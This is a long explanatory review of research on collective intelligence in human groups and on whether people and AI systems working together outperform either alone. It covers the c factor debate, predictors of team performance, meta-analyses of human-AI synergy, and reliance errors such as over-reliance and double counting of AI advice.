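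The analysis included unpublished studies, which reduces the risk that only the successes were counted, and its sample of 1,356 groups makes chance an unlikely explanation for the results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor explained 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. This is good evidence that the MIT tests consistently produce a large first factor. It does not show whether other tests would do the same, or whether other laboratories would get the same result with the MIT tests.

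Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and 1,356 groups and found a more complicated structure. The best-fitting model had three factors, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning, with general collective intelligence above them. It fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to get used to working together. In 2010, Woolley and her co-authors had reported an excellent fit for a model with a single factor.

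The new model makes the general factor harder to test. Three factors have only three correlations between them, and a general factor has three loadings, which can nearly always reproduce those correlations exactly. A model with a general ability above the three factors and a model with three correlated abilities alone therefore fit the data equally well. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a test of a prediction that follows from only one of them.

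*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Graf and colleagues also found three factors, but not the same ones: idea generation, conflict resolution and task execution.

### Recent independent studies

Rowe, Hattie and Munro ran their own experiment with 85 students at an Australian university, in 29 groups. The groups took two vocabulary tests, solved visual puzzles, brainstormed and answered questions about a short film. The best of the four models they compared had two factors, modelled on a distinction in research on individual intelligence. *Fluid* intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, and *crystallised* intelligence is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary.

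The study provides only weak evidence against a single factor, though it is often counted as a failed replication. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.26, close to the 0.28 found in 2010. Neither the one-factor model nor the two-factor model fitted well. They scored 0.69 and 0.83 on an index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The two-factor model's advantage fell just short of significance on the standard statistical test (p = 0.07).

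None of the three features that had predicted c in 2010 significantly predicted the groups' total scores. The correlation for social sensitivity was 0.27, almost the same as the original 0.26, but 29 groups are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. The other two relationships ran in the opposite direction from 2010. Groups with more women scored slightly lower and groups with less equal turn-taking scored slightly higher, although both differences could easily be due to chance.

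The results differ most from those of 2010 on the role of members' intelligence. In the Australian groups, it correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on the visual puzzles. The corresponding correlation in the first 2010 study was 0.19, even though the individual test there consisted of the same kind of puzzle. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. How the groups worked together or how much each member took part may have contributed, but nobody has tested this directly.

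Blanchard and colleagues also found a close link between group and individual intelligence. They tested 105 pairs of Australian psychology students on four tasks with clear right answers and extracted a single factor from their scores, which correlated at 0.65 with the partners' average intelligence. Social sensitivity also predicted the factor, but equal turn-taking did not.

That is much higher than the 0.15 of 2010, but the study's design made a high figure more likely. The researchers chose tasks that measure known components of individual intelligence, and they gave individuals one half of a puzzle test and pairs the other half. On the other two tasks that made up the factor, partners answered each question alone immediately before discussing it. Pairs also have less to coordinate than groups of five.

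The study also could not have done much to refute a single factor. Blanchard and colleagues dropped the fourth task, a geography quiz, because its loading was only 0.21. The quiz was also unreliable, which may explain the low loading. That left three tasks, and a single factor can exactly match almost any set of positive correlations among three tasks.

### Why a large first factor fits both readings

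Supporters and critics of the c factor disagree mostly about how to interpret the figures. Supporters point to a first factor that explains 43 or 44% of the variance, and critics often find one of similar size in their own data. In the samples that Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed, the first factor explained 43% on average, and 95% of the correlations between tasks were positive.

One disagreement is about how many abilities groups have. Suppose that two of five tasks depend on how well a group talks things through, and the other three on how well it reasons. Suppose also that tasks of the same kind correlate at 0.5, and tasks of different kinds at only 0.13. The average correlation is then 0.28 and the first factor explains 43% of the variance, as in the first 2010 study, even though the groups in this example have two largely separate abilities.

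The second factor is more informative. It explains 27% in this invented case, but would explain only about 14% if the five tasks were equally related. The real figures in 2010 were 18% and 20%, which are closer to the pattern for a single ability, though the 18% is imprecise because it comes from 40 groups.

The other disagreement is about what the general factor consists of, if there is one. Anything that helps or hinders a group on every task will produce positive correlations between task scores. The cause could be how members coordinate, as Woolley's team suggests, but it could also be their own intelligence, their effort, their fluency in the language of the test or an early quarrel. We can't tell which from the size of the first factor, because any of them could produce a factor of the same size.

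To separate these causes, researchers have to measure them. The low correlation between c and individual intelligence in the original team's data is therefore more important to their case than the 43%. Imprecise tests make such correlations look smaller than they are, but not by enough to account for one this low. Five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 give a c score with a reliability of about 0.66, on a scale where 1 means no random error. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation rises from 0.15 to only about 0.21. In those groups, c was clearly something other than the average of the members' test scores, but it may still have been effort or participation.

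### What a decisive test would look like

No independent team appears to have published a large *preregistered* test of the c factor by December 2026. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses, tasks, scoring rules and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they can't adjust these to suit the results. Henner Gimpel and colleagues preregistered an experiment in 2018 but were still collecting data when Rowe, Hattie and Hester asked for the results that September. Rowe, Hattie and Hester also note that none of the studies they reviewed directly replicated the 2010 experiments, because all of them changed the tasks or the setting in some way.

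A decisive test would need to separate the influence of the laboratory from the influence of the tasks. An independent team could give the same groups both the MIT tests and a second set chosen by critics. If the c scores from the two sets agreed closely, the factor would not be a product of one particular set of tests. Each set would need at least nine tasks, the minimum that the 2021 review gives for finding three factors with a general one above them. Only two of the 19 samples in that review had that many.

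The researchers would also have to measure individual intelligence with matching versions of the group tasks, and record how much each member contributed. The tasks that c is supposed to predict should come weeks later and include real work. In 2010, Woolley and her co-authors raised the possibility of predicting a sales team's long-term effectiveness, but most later studies have used artificial laboratory tasks.

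A particularly informative test would have each person work in several groups with different partners, and have some groups meet again with the same members. If a group's score depends only on its members as individuals, researchers could predict it from how those members did in their other groups. If a group consistently does better than predicted, and its members lose that advantage in other groups, the advantage comes from that combination of people.

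Such a study would need about 114 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. Rowe, Hattie and Munro planned for the much larger correlation of 0.52 reported in 2010, so they considered 26 groups enough. Showing that c predicts something that individual intelligence doesn't would take even more groups, because the extra contribution may be small. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 with the same probability takes 782 groups.

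If Woolley's team is right, the two sets of tasks will yield similar c scores, and these will predict how well groups do later work, even among groups whose members are equally intelligent. If Bates and Gupta are right, c will add almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers have measured individual intelligence properly. If Credé and Howardson are right, groups that do well on one set of tasks will have little advantage on the other, at least when everyone makes an effort.

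## What predicts how well a human group performs?

A manager putting together a team only needs to know what predicts good results, whether or not groups have a general intelligence. The main candidates are the members' ability, their social skill, the mix of people, how they work together, and the task. The first four can explain why one group does better than another. The task matters mostly for whether a group does better than its members would alone.

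### Members' ability

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta made the strongest case that members' intelligence predicts group performance in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). They tested the 2010 findings in three studies with 312 people, comparing members' intelligence with their groups' results on a set of tests. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither the share of women nor equal turn-taking predicted how well a group did.

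Explaining 80% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.9, whereas earlier meta-analyses of many kinds of group work found an average of 0.28. The second and third studies had 80 groups between them, according to Rowe and colleagues, which is too many for chance to explain so large a gap. A more likely reason is that the group tests required much the same abilities as the individual ones. The 80% figure may therefore be right for reasoning puzzles but far too high for a sales team.

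Blanchard and colleagues found that confidence and intelligence both strongly predicted how well student pairs performed, and that confidence was a stronger predictor than social sensitivity. The pair's gender composition made no detectable difference. Confidence could help a pair directly if the more confident partner is usually right, because the pair can then adopt that partner's answer. But able people also have good reason to be confident, so the correlation may partly reflect ability.

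A statistical analysis sorted the 105 pairs into three types. In some pairs, the partners did well both alone and together, in some they did badly both ways, and in some they did better together than alone. The partners' individual ability doesn't explain the third type, and the sample is too small to show how common that type is.

### Several causes in one experiment

Most studies examine only one or two causes, which makes it hard to compare how much each cause matters. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, varied four at once. They gave 1,200 online workers a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and the assignment must follow certain rules, such as that two particular students can't share a room or live next door to each other. The aim is to maximize the total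 value without breaking the rules.

In the first phase, everyone solved five puzzles alone and took the eyes test of social sensitivity that Woolley's team had used. In the second phase, 591 of them solved new puzzles in groups of three, communicating by text chat, and 237 worked alone. The researchers formed some groups entirely of people with above-average skill, some entirely of people with below-average skill, and some of both. They also put people with high and low scores on the eyes test in separate groups. Random grouping would have produced few groups this extreme, and the contrast made any effects easier to detect.

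| Feature of the group | Change in the group's score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Average skill (one standard deviation higher) | 0.40 |
| Diversity of skill (one standard deviation higher) | 0.16 |
| Average eyes-test score (one standard deviation higher) | 0.13 |
| Mixed rather than uniform problem-solving style | no detectable effect |

Almaatouq and colleagues then used these features to predict the scores of groups they had left out of the calculation. Average skill was about five times as important for the predictions as diversity of skill, nearly twelve times as important as the eyes test, and more important than all the other features combined. These ratios are larger than those in the table mainly because this measure grows roughly with the square of an effect.

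The comparison favoured skill in one way, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of puzzle that the groups later solved, while the eyes test is unrelated to those puzzles. An employer who knows only an applicant's general test scores would predict performance less accurately. However, the comparison also favoured the eyes test, because the researchers formed groups whose members all scored high or all scored low on it, whereas about half the groups had mixed skill.

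Even with such precise information, much of the difference between groups remained unpredictable. The four features together explained 24% of the variance in the left-out groups' scores. The best of 100 more elaborate models, which used 19 features, explained 45%.

Groups that mixed problem-solving styles did no better than uniform ones, which doesn't fit the argument that diverse groups search better. Some participants preferred to give students their favourite rooms first and fix the conflicts afterwards, and others preferred the reverse. Hong and Page's reasoning suggests that such people should get stuck in different places and so help each other. However, this result covers only one kind of diversity on one kind of puzzle, and groups may also need other kinds, such as specialised knowledge.

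### What the eyes test measures

The evidence that social skill matters depends heavily on one test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes. For each of 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes, the test-taker chooses which of four words, such as "despondent" or "sceptical", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

Nobody knows what the people in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test's photographs felt. The test's creators took the pictures from magazines and wrote the answer choices themselves. They tried 40 items on 225 people and kept the 36 for which at least half chose the intended answer and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. A high score therefore means agreement with the majority of a British sample. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese study in which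 more than 60% of participants chose a "wrong" answer to one item, and the researchers reclassified that answer as the right one.

Higgins and colleagues also analysed nine sets of scores from between 558 and 9,267 people, including those from the room-assignment experiment. None of the nine sets fitted a model in which the test measures a single ability, and models with two or three abilities were no more convincing. The total number of right answers may therefore combine several different things.

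Vocabulary probably affects scores on the eyes test. Some researchers give participants definitions of the words to reduce its influence, as in *Social Cognition Deficits and Psychopathic Traits in Young People*. Bates and Gupta found that people with higher intelligence scores also did better on the test. Effort may matter too, since someone who clicks through 36 photographs without looking closely will probably be just as careless when working in the group.

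The test predicts performance about equally well when groups communicate only by text and can't see each other's eyes. Almaatouq and colleagues think this is because the test measures a deeper understanding of other people, but vocabulary and effort would also help in a text chat. In their experiment, the test predicted scores even after they accounted for puzzle skill, so it wasn't just an indirect measure of that skill.

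Researchers usually average the members' social skill scores, which may be a mistake. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, a study of 30 groups, a group's lowest score predicted its performance, but its average did not. If larger studies confirm this, social skill resembles a conjunctive task, in which one weak member can hold the whole group back. Avoiding a very imperceptive member would then help a group more than adding a very perceptive one.

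### How members work together

Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that groups did better when members took more equal turns speaking, but neither Bates and Gupta nor Blanchard and colleagues could confirm it. The room-assignment experiment measured a different kind of turn-taking: how often members alternated in making moves in the puzzle. Groups that alternated more often were faster, though their solutions were no better. A player who makes a move while the others think saves time whether or not anyone speaks. Groups that exchanged more messages took longer and did not score significantly higher.

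All these studies observed how groups worked and measured their results in the same sessions, which leaves open which caused which. A group may do badly because one member dominates, or one member may take over because the others are stuck. Long chats may waste time, or a group may chat longer because it finds the puzzle hard. The same doubt applies to Riedl and colleagues' ranking of the collaboration process above members' skill.

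An experiment could settle this by requiring some groups but not others to take turns, or by observing how a group works in one session and measuring its results in a later one. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest limiting how many moves a player may make in a row.

### When a group is worth having

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) used the same experiment to compare the groups with people working alone. The puzzles had five levels of complexity. A simple one might have six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complex one might have 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

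To compare groups and individuals fairly, the researchers drew three people at a time from those who had worked alone and picked one of them, either at random or for the best results in the first phase. A manager could realistically choose someone by past results. Across all levels of complexity, the groups found better solutions than the people picked at random and slightly worse ones than the people picked for their earlier results.

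On complex puzzles, but not on simple ones, the groups were more efficient (in points per minute) than even the most efficient individuals because they were faster. The software recorded the time of every move, so the researchers could see where groups gained and lost time. At every level of complexity, groups lost time by continuing to experiment after finding their best solution and by taking longer to agree that they had finished. These delays stayed roughly constant, while the time that groups saved in finding their best solution grew with complexity.

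About 14% of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting groups save their best solution and appointing a leader who can declare the task finished.

However, their measure of efficiency counts only elapsed time, and a group of three uses three people's time. An employer who pays by the hour and knows who is good at the work would still get more for the money from one skilled person. The group is the better choice when meeting the deadline matters more than keeping wages down.

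Whether complexity helps groups relative to individuals depends on the task. *The Task Space* describes an experiment in which 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. It reproduced the finding that groups do better relative to individuals as room assignment becomes more complex, but in the game Whac-a-Mole they did worse relative to individuals as complexity increased. Across all combinations of task, complexity and group size, groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of cases but the best individual in only 26%.

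The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. In one task, participants built words from a set of letters. Anyone could check a word, so members could work separately and add to the total, and groups beat their best individual. In another, members wrote advertisements and had to discuss which version was more appealing, and groups had no such advantage. Groups also did relatively well on creative tasks and on tasks they could divide up.

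How well groups seem to do on creative tasks depends on what they are compared with. When participants had to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three or six people who worked separately and pooled their lists could well have produced more than the groups did.

Groups also seem to perform more consistently across tasks with clear answers. Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022), whose review *The Task Space* cites, compared 21 studies of collective intelligence. They found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others only when the tasks were *well structured*, meaning that there is a verifiably correct solution or a choice between several options, and a procedure guaranteed to lead to the solution. Unlike the finding about group advantage, this one compares groups with each other rather than with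 their own members. It fits the results on ability, because intelligence tests consist largely of well-structured problems, so a person's score should predict most about a group solving similar ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta, and Blanchard and colleagues, gave groups problems like those in intelligence tests and found that members' intelligence matters a great deal. The 2010 experiments also included brainstorming and moral judgements, where a clever member has more trouble proving that they are right.

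A sample whose members are similar in ability can also hide the effect of ability. If ability and performance correlate at 0.50 in the general population, the correlation drops to about 0.28 among people whose ability varies only half as much. Random grouping reduces the variation further because strong and weak members partly offset each other, so the averages of random groups of three vary only 58% as much as individual scores. But a narrow range of ability can't explain the whole pattern, since the student pairs showed one of the highest correlations even though students usually vary less in ability than the general public.

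These experiments may understate the importance of social skill because their sessions are short. Rowe and colleagues note that tests of collective intelligence typically last no longer than an hour or two, and each room-assignment puzzle had a ten-minute limit. People who will never meet again have little reason to build trust or resolve a quarrel. Social skill may matter more in a team that has to work together for a year, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

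### Ranking the causes

By strength of evidence, the candidates rank as follows:

1. **The task.** Researchers have varied it deliberately and assigned people at random to work alone or together, so the evidence that it affects a group's advantage is causal. It is more useful for deciding whether to form a group than for choosing its members.
2. **Members' ability.** Independent teams have found a positive effect in many kinds of work. Only its size is in serious dispute, and skill at the particular task is probably a better guide than general intelligence.
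3. **Social skill.** Three separate teams have linked scores on the eyes test to better group results. The effect is usually small, and it isn't clear how much of it comes from social skill.
4. **The way members work together.** Groups clearly lose time in reaching agreement, but there is little evidence that any particular habit, such as taking equal turns, improves their results.
5. **The mix of people.** Diversity of skill helped slightly in the room-assignment experiment and diversity of problem-solving style did not. The benefit of having more women in a group has failed to appear in several later studies.

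## Do a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two?

Groups of people usually beat their average member but not their best one. Similarly, a person and an AI system working together do better on average than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The main evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, one mostly of older kinds of AI and one of generative AI.

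### The 2024 analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used classifiers or other systems that don't generate text or images. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 effect sizes. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.23).

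Equally accurate AI advice can lead people to beat the better of the two on one task but not on another. In experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, the AI system was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird pictures. With its advice, people improved from 55% to 69% on the reviews, a large gain that still left them below the AI system. On the birds, they improved from 81% to 90%. People were already more accurate than the AI system on that task, so any gain would have counted as synergy.

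The same pattern held across the whole analysis. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = -0.54). People still benefited from the AI system's help in the second case, and gained even more over working alone (g = 0.74) than in the first. The effect of -0.54 is negative because it compares the combination with the AI system alone, not with people alone.

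The bird result still needs an explanation, because the AI system was less accurate than the people it advised. People who followed its advice at random would have scored between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, the participants must have followed it mostly when it was right and they were wrong. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI system. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

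The type of task mattered too. A person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = -0.27), and somewhat better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

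The effects vary widely around these averages. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve centred on -0.23, roughly four in ten of the combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone.

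### An analysis run by AI agents

In their October 2026 analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules in advance and had AI agents do nearly all the work. Peer-reviewed papers in English qualified if they reported an experiment comparing people alone with people using generative AI.

The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed the citations to and from every qualifying paper, which brought the total to 15,495 records. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A third read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the results. The agents repeat this cycle on a schedule, so the estimates change as new papers appear.

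| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for this comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with the better of the two | -0.23 (-0.39 to -0.07) | -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18) |
| Effect sizes for this comparison | 370 | 171 |

*Values are Hedges' g with 95% confidence intervals.*

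The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second replicates the pattern, though the same team did both. The second analysis doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the experiments involved different tasks and participants.

The shortfall of 0.35 is less certain than the gain of 0.53 over people alone. It comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the eight experiments whose results were most out of line. The gain may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if they succeed. In both comparisons, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

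The checks on the AI agents were also small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and so did an auditing agent built on a different company's model. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if 30 papers contain no errors, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain them. The two models may also make the same mistakes, which the auditor would miss.

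Vaccaro and colleagues looked for conditions that went with better results:

- **Relative ability.** People gained much more from AI help when the AI system was better than they were, mostly in decision tasks. Where people were the stronger part, the gain was not comparable. In those experiments, beating the people is the same as synergy, so the encouraging half of the 2024 result has not clearly reappeared with generative AI.
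- **Division of labour.** When people and the AI system handled different parts of a task, the results were better against both baselines.
- **Explanations.** People gained more over working alone when the AI system explained its answers. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

These findings are exploratory. The researchers tested each condition separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the evidence linking division of labour to synergy (p = 0.031) is weak enough that chance could have produced it.

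Most of the AI systems in the analysis were also probably weaker than those people were using by October 2026, because researchers need time to run and publish experiments. Newer models will raise the score of the AI system alone, but it is unclear whether they will raise the combined score as much.

Some combinations of people and recent models do beat the better of the two. In an experiment described in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with advice from a language model did about 10% better than the better of people alone or the model alone.

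### What it takes to beat the AI system

In most of these experiments, the person sees the AI system's answer and makes the final decision. For a yes-or-no question, the person gains a point by overriding wrong advice and loses one by overriding right advice. If the AI system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person overrides a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones, then

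accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*, and a person overrides its wrong answers at rate *w* and its right answers at rate *r*. Together they can be right more often than the AI system alone only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI system is right 75% of the time, its right answers are three times as common as its wrong ones, so the person has to override wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones.

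In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. When the advice came without an explanation, participants overrode 40% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. They were right in about 62% of cases, but would have been right in 75% if they had accepted every answer.

Explanations raised accuracy to about 65% because people overrode fewer of the AI system's right answers, 25% instead of 30%. They overrode about as many of the wrong answers as before, so they had not become better at finding mistakes. This may be why explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. If the AI system is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person accept its answers more often will improve the result, but acceptance alone can never raise the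 pair's accuracy above the AI system's.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Researchers call it *over-reliance* when people follow an AI system's wrong advice, and *under-reliance* when they reject its right advice.

Over-reliance can affect experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested ratings and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few real products are wrong in 30% of cases, so the experiment shows how much a wrong suggestion can influence a reader, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

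The tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it carried that label.

A more accurate AI system may make people less careful. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with professional recruiters. Recruiters with a better AI system assessed job applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

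Goh and colleagues (2024), whose study Margondai and colleagues also discuss, tested physicians on medical diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians would have gained far more by copying the model's answers, so under-reliance seems the most likely explanation for their small gain.

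The same people can make both errors. Those who judged the used cars without explanations accepted 60% of the wrong advice and rejected 30% of the right advice. Telling them to trust the AI system more would lead them to reject less of the right advice but accept more of the wrong advice, and telling them to trust it less would do the opposite. To reduce both errors, they would need a way to tell which advice is wrong.

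### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much new information the advice contains. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. The odds of illness are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An AI system reports the same odds because it has detected the same shadow. A radiologist who treats this as separate evidence will multiply the odds again and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The probability is still 80%, because the AI system has added no new information.

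*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored these estimates against the combined opinion of five specialists.

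The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent. They reduced accuracy when the AI system was uncertain or when the radiologists were already confident that a condition was absent.

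To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI system) + d × (log odds before advice)

An ideal reasoner would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only what the AI system adds to the information the reasoner already has. The radiologists gave the AI system too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*) and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

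Only the second error, double counting, can explain why advice made some decisions worse. A radiologist who only underweights the advice still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so any change of decision is an improvement. Double counting can push the estimate past the right answer, even if the radiologist also underweights the advice. In the shadow example, someone who gave the AI system half its proper weight would double the odds instead of quadrupling them and still end up too confident, at 8 to 1.

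The used-car experiment found something similar. Some participants saw two partial assessments from the same AI model, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The final advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed, but when participants could see them agree, they accepted more of the right advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Seeing them disagree had almost no effect.

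### Would people do better with feedback?

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 analysis understates how well people and AI systems can perform together, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and never told participants which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis included any such feedback. Someone who uses an AI system at work for months, by contrast, may find out where it fails.

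Compared with the better of the two, people and AI systems together did better in the experiments with feedback (g = 0.12) than in those without (g = -0.17), but the evidence for a difference is slight. The evidence is much stronger among experiments in which the AI system explained its answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without. Berger and colleagues calculate that these data are about 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. They think explanations become useful once people can check them against the outcome.

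The argument is reasonable, but these data can't establish it. None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the experiments one at a time, and feedback was still associated with better results. But the figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from -0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may therefore have removed the shortfall without producing any synergy.

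In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a better AI system when they had useful signals to learn from. Learning that the AI system is generally better can bring a person up to its level. To surpass it, the person must learn in which cases it tends to be wrong, which is possible only if those cases have something recognisable in common.

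Feedback outside the laboratory is often slow or missing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Their rate of disagreement with the system fell a lot over time and then levelled off. They may have learned when to rely on it, or stopped checking so carefully. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing who was right when the radiologists and the system disagreed.

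A proper test of the argument would give feedback to a random half of the participants and score only the later cases. If Berger and colleagues are right, the group with feedback should override more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

### As the AI system becomes the stronger part

The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If the system is right 75% of the time, the person has to override its wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate of its right ones. That ratio has to exceed 9 if the system is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. The possible gain also shrinks, because even perfect corrections can add only one percentage point to a score of 99%.

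The people involved must also be right where the AI system is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions of fact, reasoning, reading and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and to people without special expertise. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of several people got 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore have reached only about 78%.

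The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, a difference of about one question in 122. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly. On those it got wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Experts might have corrected more of its mistakes.

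Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled what happens when AI improves but people continue to double count its evidence. The result depends on how much of the AI system's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, a person with AI advice does best at first, and the AI system alone does best once it is good enough.
- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI system makes the person worse. Advice from a better one helps, until the AI system becomes so good that it does best alone.
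- With a lot of overlap, a person with AI advice never does best. The person alone is the best choice until the AI system alone overtakes them.

In all three cases, the AI system alone eventually performs best, assuming people never learn to use the advice better. If they do learn, it takes longer for them to become a drawback.

A person can still be useful when the AI system is better on average, especially if the person knows something it doesn't. The radiologists' estimates became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI system didn't have. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well an ideal statistical combination of the radiologists' and the AI system's separate judgements would do. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI system alone. This calculation leaves out the errors people make when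 they combine an AI system's judgement with their own.

Until radiologists can avoid those errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol (summarised in RSNA, 2025). The recommendation may not apply to newer AI systems, because the experiment tested a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray. A system that also used the clinical history would probably be more accurate, but it would share more of the radiologist's information, which makes double counting more likely.

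## When do mixed groups beat both people and AI systems?

Combinations of people and AI systems do worse on average than the better of the two alone, but some do better than both. In the best-known case, physicians and language models worked separately, and a fixed rule combined their answers.

### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals share and solve cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses, each a ranked list of one or more conditions. The researchers asked five language models for their five most probable diagnoses in every case, then simulated mixed groups without any physician seeing a model's answer.

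People and models often use different names for the same disease, so software first matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. Each member gave 1 point to their first diagnosis, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on, multiplied by the member's weight. The group's answer ranked the diagnoses by total points. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A member received a higher weight for being right when others in the group were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

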